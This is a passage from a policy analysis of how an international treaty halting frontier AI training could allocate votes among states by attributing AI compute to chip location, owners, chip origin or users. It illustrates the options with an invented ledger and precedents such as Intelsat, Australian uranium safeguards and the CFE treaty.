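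According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that the department had rescinded the rule without taking the formal steps needed to repeal it. The rule therefore remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, although officials weren't enforcing it.

The bureau promised a replacement, but none with similar worldwide limits is known. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that on the day of the announcement the bureau issued guidance on preventing the diversion of chips and on their use for training AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is narrower than the old rule. It replaced a presumption against exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau with case-by-case review. It covers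 who may buy American chips and doesn't provide a new way to divide the world's compute among owners.

### Joint ventures and special-purpose companies

Even if states agreed on a test of nationality, they would still have to identify the owner of the compute. Epoch AI assigns ownership without applying strict legal criteria. It credits some compute to a technology company even though a developer or outside investors own part of it, often through a joint venture or a special-purpose company that holds the asset. Its examples are some of xAI's data centres and Meta's planned Hyperion site. This makes sense for researchers who want to know which companies control AI compute, but investors' governments might not accept it as a way to allocate votes.

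Suppose a Gulf investment fund owns 80% of a special-purpose company and an American AI company owns 20%. The American company runs the data centre and uses all the chips. A majority-ownership test credits all the compute to the Gulf state, while a test based on day-to-day control credits it all to the United States. Dividing the compute by shareholding gives the Gulf state 80%.

If companies like this held all 80 American-owned units in the ledger's Gulf state, dividing them would cut the American total from 755 units to 691. A majority-ownership test would cut it to 675. The United States could still lift the halt alone, but under the majority-ownership test it would have only eight units to spare. A few similar deals elsewhere would remove its majority.

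A host government could gain votes by requiring local investors to hold a majority stake before it approved a data centre, even if the foreign partner still made all the important decisions. A control test would prevent this, but governments would have to agree on what counts as control. The partners might split control, with one appointing the managers and the other able to veto large training runs.

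Loans are easier to deal with. Some technology companies fully own their data centres but use them as collateral for debt. There is no reason to give the lender's state votes while the company keeps up its payments. If the company defaulted and the lender took over the chips, the treaty could transfer the votes to the lender's state.

### Leased chips and foreign shareholders

The legal owner of leased chips may play little part in running them. A bank could own chips and lease them to a data centre company for most of their useful lives. Counting by the owner's nationality would credit the chips to the bank's home state, even though the data centre company can switch them off. Access to some chips also passes through more than one company. Microsoft, for example, obtains some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers.

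A treaty could credit chips on long leases to the company renting them and chips on short leases to their legal owner. This would keep votes from moving whenever a contract ended, but companies would have an incentive to set lease lengths just above or below the cutoff. It would also base the rule less on ownership and more on control. In 1960, states had a similar dispute over whether to count merchant ships by where they were registered or by who really owned them.

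Foreign shareholding is a weaker objection to crediting compute to the owner's state. Under the Barcelona Traction judgment, a shareholder has no right to a company's assets while the company exists. Someone in Norway with a few shares in Google's parent company can't order it to stop a training run, and neither can the Norwegian government.

If a treaty divided the votes for a company's compute by shareholding, rich states could buy votes. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so a state whose investment fund bought a tenth of Google's parent company would gain about 2.5% of all votes without building a data centre or controlling the company. Counting only controlling shareholders would prevent this, and would still credit a foreign government that bought a whole company.

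A takeover of that kind could change the balance of votes quickly. Under the location rule, a company needs sites and electricity before it can shift many votes, but under an ownership rule it might only need to change its legal home or accept a foreign buyer. If Google's parent became a company of another state, about 25% of the world's votes would move to that state without any chips being moved. The American government would presumably try to stop this, and a headquarters or ultimate-parent test would at least prevent a purely formal move from shifting votes. A treaty could also fix each company's nationality as of an earlier date, but it would then need a separate rule for new companies and genuine sales.

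## Counting compute by the origin of the chips

An origin rule would credit each chip to the state that supplied it, which stays the same even if the chip is moved or its owner is taken over. Hawkins and colleagues include the nationality of chip vendors as the third level of compute sovereignty, but nobody seems to have proposed it as a basis for votes. The case for it has to draw on export controls and an older system for tracking uranium.

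### Why the origin state has a claim

An origin state can decide who gets its chips. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian-owned one.

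Licences can also limit quantities. Under the January 2026 policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers sales to China case by case only if total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than 50% of shipments to American customers. If American customers had received 200,000 of a chip, buyers in China and Macau could get at most 100,000.

Controls like these would affect voting weights even if a treaty did not count compute by origin. Limits on sales to China would hold down China's share under a location rule, and the exemption for American companies in Malaysia would help the United States under an ownership rule. Supporters of an origin rule could argue that the treaty might as well make the supplier's power explicit.

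Some conditions still apply after the chips are sold. The November rule restricts data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than about 760 H100e of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. (The threshold is 12 million on the score used to define the H100e, and 12,000,000 / 15,840 is about 760.) According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre may need new authorisation for chips it has already installed if it later starts serving such customers.

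The supplier also controls replacements and additions. Suppose it cut off a state with 10% of the world's compute. If global compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the state's share would fall to about 3% (10 / 330) after a year, even if all its existing chips still worked.

An origin rule would also be relatively easy to administer. Inspectors wouldn't have to find smuggled chips to count them toward a state's votes, because a chip's origin doesn't change when it moves. Five designers account for the large majority of global AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so states could get most of the figures they need through a treaty that requires those five companies to open their records.

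### Designers, factories and suppliers

The records would be less useful if states disagreed about what "origin" meant. The simplest test is the designer's nationality. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip shipments in the last quarter of 2025, gives these totals in H100e: Nvidia 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Huawei is Chinese and the other four are American, so the United States would get about 97% of that quarter's compute and China 3%. The chart leaves out smaller designers, including China's Cambricon, so China's share was probably somewhat higher.

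But other companies besides the designer help make a chip. After TSMC makes the circuits, TSMC or a separate packaging company joins them to memory chips, sometimes in another country. The main memory suppliers are the American company Micron and the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung, according to *Sovereign Compute*, a blog post by ciphertalk on the AI supply chain.

The invented ledger has 940 American-designed units and 60 Chinese-designed ones. Suppose TSMC made all 940 in Taiwan, using only South Korean memory and ASML's Dutch lithography machines. If the other 60 count as Chinese under every definition, the percentages of all votes are:

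| Meaning of origin | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 94 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Place of manufacture | 0 | 94 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Supplier of memory | 0 | 0 | 94 | 0 | 6 |
| Supplier of lithography machines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 6 |

Each of the first four could lift the halt on its own under the definition that favours it. The real figures would be less extreme, if only because Micron would give the United States some of the votes for memory. But the supply chain doesn't show which definition is right, since each supplier provides something very hard to replace.

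### Taiwan's place in a treaty

If origin meant the place of manufacture, a treaty would have to settle whether Taiwan could vote. China claims Taiwan as its own territory, most governments don't recognise it as a state, and it has no seat at the United Nations. It has belonged to the World Trade Organization since 2002, but as a separate customs territory. China accepted that arrangement, but it would be much harder to persuade China to accept a treaty that gave Taiwan 94% of the votes.

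The obvious alternatives are just as bad, because both would give China 100% of the votes in the ledger. The treaty could credit Taiwan's output to China, even though Beijing can't give orders to TSMC, or it could leave Taiwanese-made chips out of the count, so that only the 60 Chinese units remained. The United States would be unlikely to sign either version.

National regulations can avoid this dispute. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule lists Taiwan separately among the places where a chip designer may be based to qualify for easier treatment. The United States didn't need China's agreement to write that list.

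Manufacturing in the United States helps only a little so far. TSMC has a factory in Arizona, but there seems to be no reliable public count of its share of the world's AI chips. Taiwan would lose its two-thirds majority in the ledger if factories elsewhere made at least 274 of the 940 American-designed units, or 29%. The United States could lift the halt alone only if its factories made at least 667, or 71%. Arizona's share of the chips in use is probably well below 29%, because the factory only started volume production in late 2024.

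American trade policy must still allow for foreign manufacturing. Advanced chips for China must pass through the United States for laboratory testing, and Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that foreign-made ones would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entry. The American share could rise quickly as new chips outnumber old ones, but a treaty would have to specify whether a chip counts as American if its circuits are made in Arizona and it is packaged in Taiwan.

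### American control over chips made abroad

The United States already claims authority over many chips made in Taiwan. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers goods of American origin "wherever located", and foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of controlled American parts or software. It also covers some foreign goods with no American parts, under the foreign direct product rule.

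For AI chips, the first condition is that the chip, or the computer containing it, appears on a list of controlled products. The second is a link to American technology, which can take two forms. The chip may be the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as a controlled design. Or the factory may use essential equipment, which can include testing equipment, that is itself the direct product of American technology. An Nvidia chip made by TSMC could meet the second condition either way, and a British-designed chip could meet it through the factory's equipment, because that form of the link doesn't depend on who designed the chip.

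The third condition is the chip's destination. As of November 2024, according to BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the rule covered chips bound for particular groups of countries, including China, or for companies based in China and other embargoed countries, wherever those companies operated. The AI Diffusion Rule rewrote this condition in 2025, and by April 2026 the regulations covered chips going to "any location worldwide". Not every sale needed a licence, because other provisions determine which covered goods require one.

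BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the new rule restored the earlier licence requirements for the listed groups of countries and added new ones for Malaysia and the other four. The current system therefore requires licences for fewer countries than the Diffusion Rule did, but the new restriction on data centres serving Chinese companies applies worldwide.

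The November rule also affects factories directly. Holland & Knight says chip manufacturers and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Designers based in Israel can't get authorized status, so they need approval. The United States therefore has some control over whose designs a Taiwanese factory may deliver, which is a good argument for treating the United States as the origin state even when the chips are made in Taiwan.

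It is a weaker argument for votes, because the United States decides for itself how far its claim extends. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the bureau appears to be asserting broader authority, since it had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. If any use of American equipment were enough to make a chip American, the United States might claim some of China's 60 units. Other governments might tolerate such claims as a condition of buying chips without accepting them as a way to allocate votes.

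### How Australia keeps track of its uranium

Uranium exports are a closer precedent for a treaty, because the buyers' governments have agreed to the supplier's conditions. Australia exports uranium only under nuclear safeguards agreements. It calls the uranium, and any nuclear material derived from it, Australian Obligated Nuclear Material. The importing country needs Australia's consent to transfer this material to a third country, enrich it to 20% or more uranium-235, or reprocess the spent fuel to separate plutonium. Australia can give consent in advance for an agreed programme.

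Uranium from different countries often gets mixed during processing, so nobody can trace the Australian atoms. Inspectors and operators instead rely on two accounting principles, equivalence and proportionality.

Suppose a plant mixes 100 tonnes of Australian uranium with 300 tonnes of the same kind from elsewhere. Under the equivalence principle, the operator can designate any 100 of the 400 tonnes as Australian, because the atoms are interchangeable. Now suppose a reactor uses 20 tonnes of fuel, 5 of which carry the Australian obligation, and the spent fuel contains 200 kilograms of plutonium. The proportionality principle assigns 25% of the plutonium, or 50 kilograms, to Australia. The operator needs Australia's consent to separate those 50 kilograms, although the plutonium didn't exist when the uranium left Australia.

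The accounts seem to work in practice. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) reported that all Australian obligated material was "satisfactorily accounted for" in 2015–16. ASNO helps run the system, so this isn't an independent assessment, but it does suggest that a supplier can keep track of material long after selling it.

Chips should be easier to track than uranium, because they have serial numbers and don't mix. The AI models trained on them would be harder. If a company trained a model on 3,000 American chips and 1,000 equally powerful Chinese ones, proportionality would make the model 75% American, but nobody could set aside the American three-quarters as they could with plutonium. The United States briefly tried to extend its controls from chips to models. The Diffusion Rule covered some advanced models' weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model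 behaves) and had a foreign direct product rule for them. Holland & Knight report that the November rule removed both.

### A right of consent instead of a vote

Australia's consent rights apply only to its own material. They don't give it extra votes at the International Atomic Energy Agency, where each member has one vote. The agency considers uranium production when choosing some members of its Board of Governors, but a large producer on the Board still has only one vote.

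Several suppliers can also hold rights over the same material. Australian uranium enriched in the United States can carry both Australian and American obligations, so a buyer may need consent from both governments. In the ledger, the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could each have a right of consent over the same 940 units. Nobody would have to decide which was the true origin state, because consent rights, unlike voting weights, don't have to add up to 100%.

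A treaty on AI could work the same way. Even after states vote to lift the halt, each supplier could refuse to let anyone use its chips for training runs above the limit. The United States could then keep 940 units out of those runs but couldn't end the halt for everyone else, whereas 94% of the general vote would let it do both.

If four suppliers held consent rights, any one of them could block training on nearly all the world's chips, perhaps to win concessions on something unrelated. A treaty could reduce that risk by limiting consent rights to designers' home states or by specifying the grounds for refusal. Even so, the uranium precedent supports a right of consent much better than it supports a share of the vote, since Australia has a right of consent but gets no extra votes.

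### Chips already delivered

Both versions of the origin claim depend on how much influence the supplier keeps after delivery. A power company has to keep buying nuclear fuel, but a data centre can use the same chips for years, and a training run usually takes only months.

An export licence can't switch off a chip. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions, tighter licensing and a worse status in the American export control system, and their companies risk temporary export bans. Those penalties could be severe for a country that expects to buy more chips, but they might come too late to stop a government that already has enough for one important run. The United States could also act through American operators, as Richardson and colleagues suggest, but that control depends on who runs the data centre, so it supports crediting the compute to the operator's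 state more than to the chips' state of origin.

China hosts and owns 150 units in the ledger, 90 of them American-designed. An origin rule would give the United States the votes for those 90, even though it could not order a training run on them or reliably prevent one. Origin would be a better basis for votes on how many new chips to produce and sell, because suppliers control that directly.

### China's own chips

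American suppliers have even less influence over the 60 units that China designed itself. They might be able to withhold equipment from the factories, but they couldn't refuse consent for training on chips they hadn't supplied. Chinese production is already large enough for this to matter. The 132,000 H100e that Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025 equaled about two-thirds of the original Colossus.

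A voting rule based on who designed the chips would also encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose Chinese companies wanted another 100 units. If they bought them from American designers, the United States would have 1,040 of 1,100 units, or 94.5%, up slightly from 94%. If China designed and made them itself, its share would rise from 6% to 14.5%. China would therefore have another reason to expand its chip industry during a halt, and the United States would gain votes by selling China the chips it now restricts for security reasons.

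## Counting compute by who uses it

A user rule credits each chip to the state of the company or public body that runs its work on it, which is often a tenant in somebody else's data centre. American-designed chips that Chinese developers use for their own work would count towards China's votes, whereas an origin rule would credit them to the United States. No one is known to advocate a user rule for dividing votes over AI, but from 1973 the international satellite organisation Intelsat weighted votes on its board by how much each member used its satellites.

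### The developer decides what to train

A halt restricts training, which the developer carries out. The landlord supplies the machines, but the developer chooses the data, writes the training code and usually keeps the finished model. If a government ordered one landlord to stop OpenAI's training runs, OpenAI could look for another, and it already rents from several. An order to OpenAI itself would apply wherever it rented.

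American regulators already consider who uses compute as well as who owns it, since they restrict data centres that serve companies based in China. A user rule would also give some weight to countries that rely on rented compute. An ownership rule would give a country no votes for the compute its companies and universities rent from American clouds.

The tenant can refuse to start a training run, but it can't carry one out if the landlord cuts off its access. The user state, like the host state, therefore has a better claim to a say in stopping a run than in starting one.

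### How much the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a dataset launched in September, estimates the compute available to five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so the researchers often work from indirect evidence, such as the power capacity of data centres and spending on compute. They give each uncertain input a range of values, then calculate the developer's total many times, each time drawing a new value from every range. They report the median and the interval containing the middle 90% of results. They acknowledge some guesswork in setting the ranges, and say the estimates for DeepMind and Meta are especially uncertain.

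OpenAI is the easiest case. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a more tentative analysis from May, the starting point is OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Given the power that each generation of Nvidia chips needs and a plausible mix of chips, that comes to about 1.7 million H100e. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year lead to a broadly similar number. The May analysis gives these estimates for the end of 2025:

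| Developer | Compute used (H100e) | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Mostly rented |
| xAI | 600,000–700,000 | Mostly its own data centres |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's 4–5 million | Parent company |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Mostly parent company |

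Between 12 and 16 million H100e were probably in operation worldwide at the time, depending on how long buyers took to install new chips. OpenAI therefore used between 10% and 15% of the total, and the five developers together probably used less than half.

A company can own much more compute than it uses, or much less. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as recommendation systems. Epoch AI isn't sure DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, even though OpenAI rents most of what it uses.

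Most of this makes no difference to a count by nationality. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, both companies are American. The user rule gives a different result from the ownership rule only when the chips' owner and user come from different states, and there is little data on such cases. The September dataset can't be used to calculate voting weights, because it doesn't yet cover Chinese developers and there seems to be no breakdown by nationality of the compute that the five leading developers don't use.

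### The ledger by user

In the invented ledger, suppose that Gulf users rent 30 of the 80 American-owned units in the Gulf state, and that local users rent 40 of the 75 American-owned units in the "other" states. The owners of all the remaining units have the same nationality as the users. The American total is then 755 − 30 − 40 = 685 units. As percentages of all votes:

| Attribution rule | United States | Gulf state | China | Others |
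|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Nationality of the owner | 75.5 | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Nationality of the user | 68.5 | 5 | 15 | 11.5 |

The United States can still lift the halt alone, but with only 18 units to spare. If foreign companies rented another 19 units from American owners, the United States would have 666 and need another state's support.

A single contract could be that large. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100e, nearly 2% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, or about 19 units in the ledger. The deal would not have moved any votes because both companies are American, but the same lease signed by a European company could have ended America's two-thirds majority.

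China's share is 15% only if Chinese companies rent nothing abroad. If they took 20 of the units that American companies still use in the "other" states, China would have 17% and the United States 66.5%, just short of two-thirds. Protecting its votes would then give the United States another reason, besides security, to keep Chinese tenants out of American-owned data centres.

### How Intelsat tied votes to use

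Intelsat ran the first global system of commercial communications satellites. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), opened for signature in 1964, required only two governments to start it. By 1996, Intelsat had 139 member countries. It owned the satellites, and its members paid to send telephone calls, data and television through them.

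Permanent agreements replaced the interim one in 1973, and a compute treaty could borrow their way of dealing with private companies. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), each state either signed a separate Operating Agreement itself or designated a public or private telecommunications company to sign it. The United States designated Comsat, a private company. The signatories contributed the capital and paid for their use of the system, and domestic law governed each designated company's relations with its own government.

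Intelsat based each signatory's investment share on its average daily charges. It divided the charges the signatory owed for the previous six months by the number of days they covered, ignoring charges that covered fewer than 90 days. A signatory that owed $9 million for 180 days would average $50,000 a day, and if the averages of all signatories came to $1 million, its share would be 5%. Intelsat recalculated the shares every 1 March and adjusted them when members joined or left. Every signatory had a share of at least 0.05%, even if it hadn't used the satellites.

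Votes on the Board of Governors were proportional to the part of these shares that came from certain kinds of use, mainly international public services such as telephone calls between countries. Ordinary domestic traffic could increase a signatory's investment without giving it more votes. No Governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other Governors divided any excess equally. A substantive decision that wasn't unanimous needed support from either at least four Governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the Governors, regardless of their votes.

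In Intelsat's Assembly of Parties, by contrast, each state had one vote. The Assembly dealt with matters that concerned members as sovereign states, including amendments to the main agreement. Ending a halt on a dangerous technology seems closer to those matters than to running satellites, so Intelsat's example could support giving states equal votes on it. A defender of weighted voting could reply that the Assembly mostly made recommendations on general policy, while the Board ran the system.

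The American share of Intelsat fell over time. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025), in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, put it at 60.1% in 1964, based on estimates of telephone traffic. It was probably nearer 61%, because they also say it could not fall below 50.5% after new members took their maximum of 17% (50.5 / 0.83 = 60.8). The 40% cap applied from 1973. By July 1996 Comsat's investment share was 19%, still the largest of any member, according to GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996). Shares could also rise. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports an increase of about 2% in one year, based on usage and investment.

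### Intelsat's voting rules in the ledger

Intelsat aimed for about twenty Governors. If the ledger's states had twenty, the cap would cut the United States from 68.5% to 40%, and the other nineteen would each gain 1.5 points. China would have 16.5%, the Gulf state 6.5% and the remaining seventeen Governors 37% together. To reach two-thirds, the United States would need another 26.7 points, more than China and the Gulf state have together. But the seventeen could also lift the halt over the objections of the United States, China and the Gulf state, because they would be all but three of the Board. Negotiators would probably want to leave out the provision that lets all but three Governors do this.

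The 1964 agreement used a simpler rule to make the largest member find partners. On fourteen kinds of important decision, the supporters' votes had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. The United States, with 68.5%, could meet this requirement if it had the support of China, or of the Gulf state and most of the others. The rule would also work if the treaty counted compute by location or by owner. If it counted by designer, the rest of the world would have only 6% and no important decision could pass.

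Satellite use was much easier to measure than chip use would be. Intelsat owned the system and billed every customer at the same rate for the same type of service. Cloud prices vary, and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium for Colossus 1. A count based on bills would give a state more credit when its companies overpay for rented compute, and would miss developers that use their own chips. A treaty would do better to count H100e multiplied by hours of use.

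Intelsat's signatories also had less reason to exaggerate their use. A larger share meant a larger capital contribution, and a signatory could ask for a smaller increase in its share if others agreed to take on more. Under a compute treaty, states that reported more use would gain votes without paying for them, unless the treaty required payment.

### What Forethought takes from Intelsat

In a study for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar consider Intelsat as a model for building AGI. They argue that weighted voting kept the United States in primary control, while the larger majorities required for important decisions gave its allies real influence. They also credit the interim agreement with speeding up negotiations, since governments could leave difficult questions until later. The agreement was signed only two years after the American law that created Comsat.

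States could try the same with compute by adopting a provisional attribution rule and agreeing to revise it. The United States accepted less influence over Intelsat later in return for control over the early decisions. This approach would be riskier for a halt than it was for Intelsat, because if the first vote lifts the halt and training resumes, a better rule may come too late to matter.

MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge other differences between AI and satellites. Companies own almost all AI chips, and the United States depends on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers for AI in a way it didn't depend on its allies' technology for satellites. MacAskill and Hadshar leave open how an AI project should weight its members' votes.

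The later plan from Forethought, which its author describes as work in progress, borrows from Intelsat but drops its link between use and votes, basing votes on equity instead. The United States would get 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15%. Countries in good standing would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States, but neither its location nor its use would affect votes.

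### Renting votes and reselling compute

Tenants can rent chips by the hour, so a single day's count would soon be out of date. A treaty could copy Intelsat by averaging use over six months, ignoring short rentals and keeping the result for a year. A state could then no longer gain votes by renting chips for a weekend, though it still could by planning ahead.

Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. At that price, a government could rent the same machines for six months, for up to $7.5 billion, and gain about 2% of the world's votes, or somewhat more. It wouldn't have to wait for anyone to build a data centre or find useful work for the chips. It could leave them idle if the treaty counted leases, or run pointless calculations if the treaty counted operations.

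Resale makes the user harder to identify. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for customers of its Azure cloud service. If a German bank uses one of them, the user could be the bank, which submits the questions, OpenAI, which shares in the revenue, or Microsoft, which runs the machines. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether this compute should count as OpenAI's, because OpenAI has no operational control over it. Including it would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%, and by 50% at most. The choice between OpenAI and Microsoft wouldn't affect the American vote, but counting the bank as the user would move some of that vote to Germany.

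Intelsat avoided this problem by stopping the count at the signatory. Comsat and its counterparts generally resold satellite services to customers at home, and Intelsat didn't count the callers separately. Stopping at the first buyer would work less well for compute, because Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out again. For a halt, a better test would be which company can choose the training program that runs on the chips. A developer that rented whole clusters through Microsoft would then get credit, but the bank wouldn't. Inspectors would have to see contracts or usage records to apply the test, and tenants might not want to share them.

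### When the training stops

The most serious problem is that a halt stops the activity that gives the user state its claim. If votes depended on current frontier training, every state that complied with the halt would have no votes, and a state that cheated openly could be the only one with any.

Counting all use would avoid this, but it would give votes for work that has little to do with the halt. Meta, for example, uses many of its chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Complying with the halt could also reduce a state's share, because developers that could no longer train new models might give up some of their leases. If foreign tenants took over 30 units from American developers in the ledger, the United States would fall to 65.5% and lose its power to lift the halt alone.

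A treaty could instead use records of training from before the halt. That would keep the connection between votes and training, but it would reward the states whose developers had raced hardest, and developers would have a reason to rush if they knew the period in advance. Moving that period by a year could also change the weight that OpenAI's use gave the United States by about a third. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew roughly fourfold during 2025, from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100e, while the world's total tripled.

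## Dividing the credit, or leaving offshore compute out

In the invented ledger, the host state differs from the owner's state for only 155 of the 1,000 units: the 80 American-owned units in the Gulf state and the 75 in the "other" states. A treaty could split the credit for those units between host and owner, let the two governments settle it by agreement, or give it to neither. Nobody seems to advocate any of these options for a vote on a halt, but governments have negotiated similar arrangements for tanks, emergency oil, and the fuel burned by ships and aircraft.

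### Half to the host and half to the owner

With an equal split, the United States keeps its 600 domestic units and gets half of the 155 offshore ones, for a total of 677.5. The Gulf state has 20 + 40 = 60, China still has 150, and the others have 75 + 37.5 = 112.5. The United States therefore gets 67.75% of the vote, the Gulf state 6%, China 15% and the others 11.25%. Each figure is the average of the state's shares by location and by owner.

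The United States can therefore lift the halt alone, but with only about 11 units to spare. If its companies moved 22 units from Iowa to the Gulf, it would lose half the credit for each and drop to 666.5, just below the two-thirds it needs.

The result also depends on the ratio. If owners get 43% of the credit for offshore chips and hosts get 57%, the United States falls just short of two-thirds. Negotiators who agreed to split the credit would still have to argue about the ratio, and there is no obvious principle for choosing one. Norway proposed a similar compromise in the 1960 shipping dispute, an adjustment of ship tonnage.

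The split makes votes harder to manipulate. Moving a chip abroad shifts half as many votes as it would under the location rule, and selling a company to foreigners shifts half as many as it would under the ownership rule, at least for its offshore chips. But inspectors would need to know both where each chip is and which country its owner belongs to, so disputes over corporate nationality would also arise under the split.

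With real data, the ratio might not matter at a two-thirds threshold. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute is in the United States and that five American hyperscalers own 71%. The estimates cover different periods, but any weighted average of the two is above two-thirds.

### Tanks with two ceilings

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set equal limits on the main weapons of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Warsaw Pact no longer existed by 1999, when thirty states signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999). In a fact sheet, the White House (1999) called the old limits obsolete and said each state would now have its own.

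Each state got a national ceiling on the weapons it held anywhere in the treaty area, which ran from the Atlantic to the Urals. A state with territory in the area also got a territorial ceiling on the tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery within its borders, including those of foreign armies. An American tank in Germany would have counted against both the American national ceiling and the German territorial ceiling:

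| State | National ceiling for tanks | Territorial ceiling for tanks |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3,444 | 4,704 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 143 |
| United States | 1,812 | None |

If Germany had kept its full 3,444 tanks at home, it could have hosted 1,260 foreign ones. Luxembourg could have hosted 143 without having any of its own. A foreign army also needed the host's explicit consent in advance.

The national ceiling limited the size of an army, while the territorial one, as the Arms Control Association explains, was meant to prevent a build-up in a particular area. A halt could cap compute the same way, with one limit on what a state's companies own worldwide and another on what is located on its territory.

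The agreement never came into force. The Dutch Treaty Database reports that Russia's parliament passed a ratification law and urged the remaining states to follow, but NATO refused to ratify, according to doc.surf's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The agreement shows that thirty governments were willing to count the same tank for two states, but not that the system would have worked.

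### Why double counting distorts a vote

Double counting is harmless for ceilings because nobody adds the two lists together. If a tank appears in both, both governments have to count it toward their limits. But a voting weight is a share of a total, and counting some chips twice makes the total bigger.

Suppose the treaty credited each of the 155 offshore units in full to both the host and the owner. The total would rise to 1,155, and China's 150 units would fall from 15% of the vote to 13%, although nothing about its chips had changed. The table gives the percentages, rounded where necessary:

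| Credit for offshore units | United States | Gulf state | China | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to the host | 60 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| All to the owner | 75.5 | 2 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Half to each | 67.75 | 6 | 15 | 11.25 |
| In full to both | 65.4 | 8.7 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| To neither | 71.0 | 2.4 | 17.8 | 8.9 |

Double counting would also reward friendly states for building data centres on each other's territory. If American companies moved 100 units from Iowa to a Gulf state, those units would count for the Gulf state while still counting for the United States. The two countries' combined share would rise from 74% to 76%, and everyone else's would fall. With an equal split, their combined share would stay at 73.75%.

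### Oil stored in another country

Many oil-importing countries have to keep emergency oil stocks, and some store part of them abroad. Both the International Energy Agency (IEA), a club of mostly oil-importing countries, and the European Union let a state count oil stored abroad toward its requirement under an agreement with the host country. According to the preamble to the EU's rules, *Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (2009), the EU wanted its system to be closer to the IEA's, which bases each country's obligation on its net oil imports.

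The preamble accepts stocks held under bilateral agreements and "tickets", which are contractual rights to buy a certain amount of somebody else's oil. Suppose an Irish agency buys a ticket for 100,000 tonnes of a Danish company's oil. The oil can stay in the company's tank in Denmark, but it counts towards Ireland's emergency stock, not Denmark's.

Double counting would be dangerous here, because in a crisis two governments might rely on the same barrels. According to a mid-term evaluation published by the Austrian Parliament, the directive has avoided double counting and clarified the rules on who may own the stocks.

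The directive also considers whether oil would be available in an emergency. States may count oil in refinery tanks, bulk terminals and tankers in port. They may never count oil in pipelines, rail tank cars or service stations, or crude not yet produced. A compute treaty could similarly count installed chips but leave out those in transit or on order.

Privately owned oil can count. Stocks held by large consumers, for example, can count if the law requires those stocks or the government otherwise controls them. The oil rules are therefore a precedent for crediting a state with company property abroad, if the state can get that property when needed.

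### Letting the two governments agree

Under a compute treaty, the United States and the Gulf state could decide between themselves how to credit the 80 American-owned units in the Gulf. They know more about their data centres than other governments do, and a written agreement would prevent both from claiming the same chips.

But the two governments could also use the agreement to trade votes. Suppose offshore chips count for the host unless the governments agree otherwise. The United States has 600 units and needs 67 more. It could offer the Gulf state easier access to new chips, or military protection, in return for the credit for 67 units. The total would still be 1,000, but a deal China had no part in would take away its power to help block a decision.

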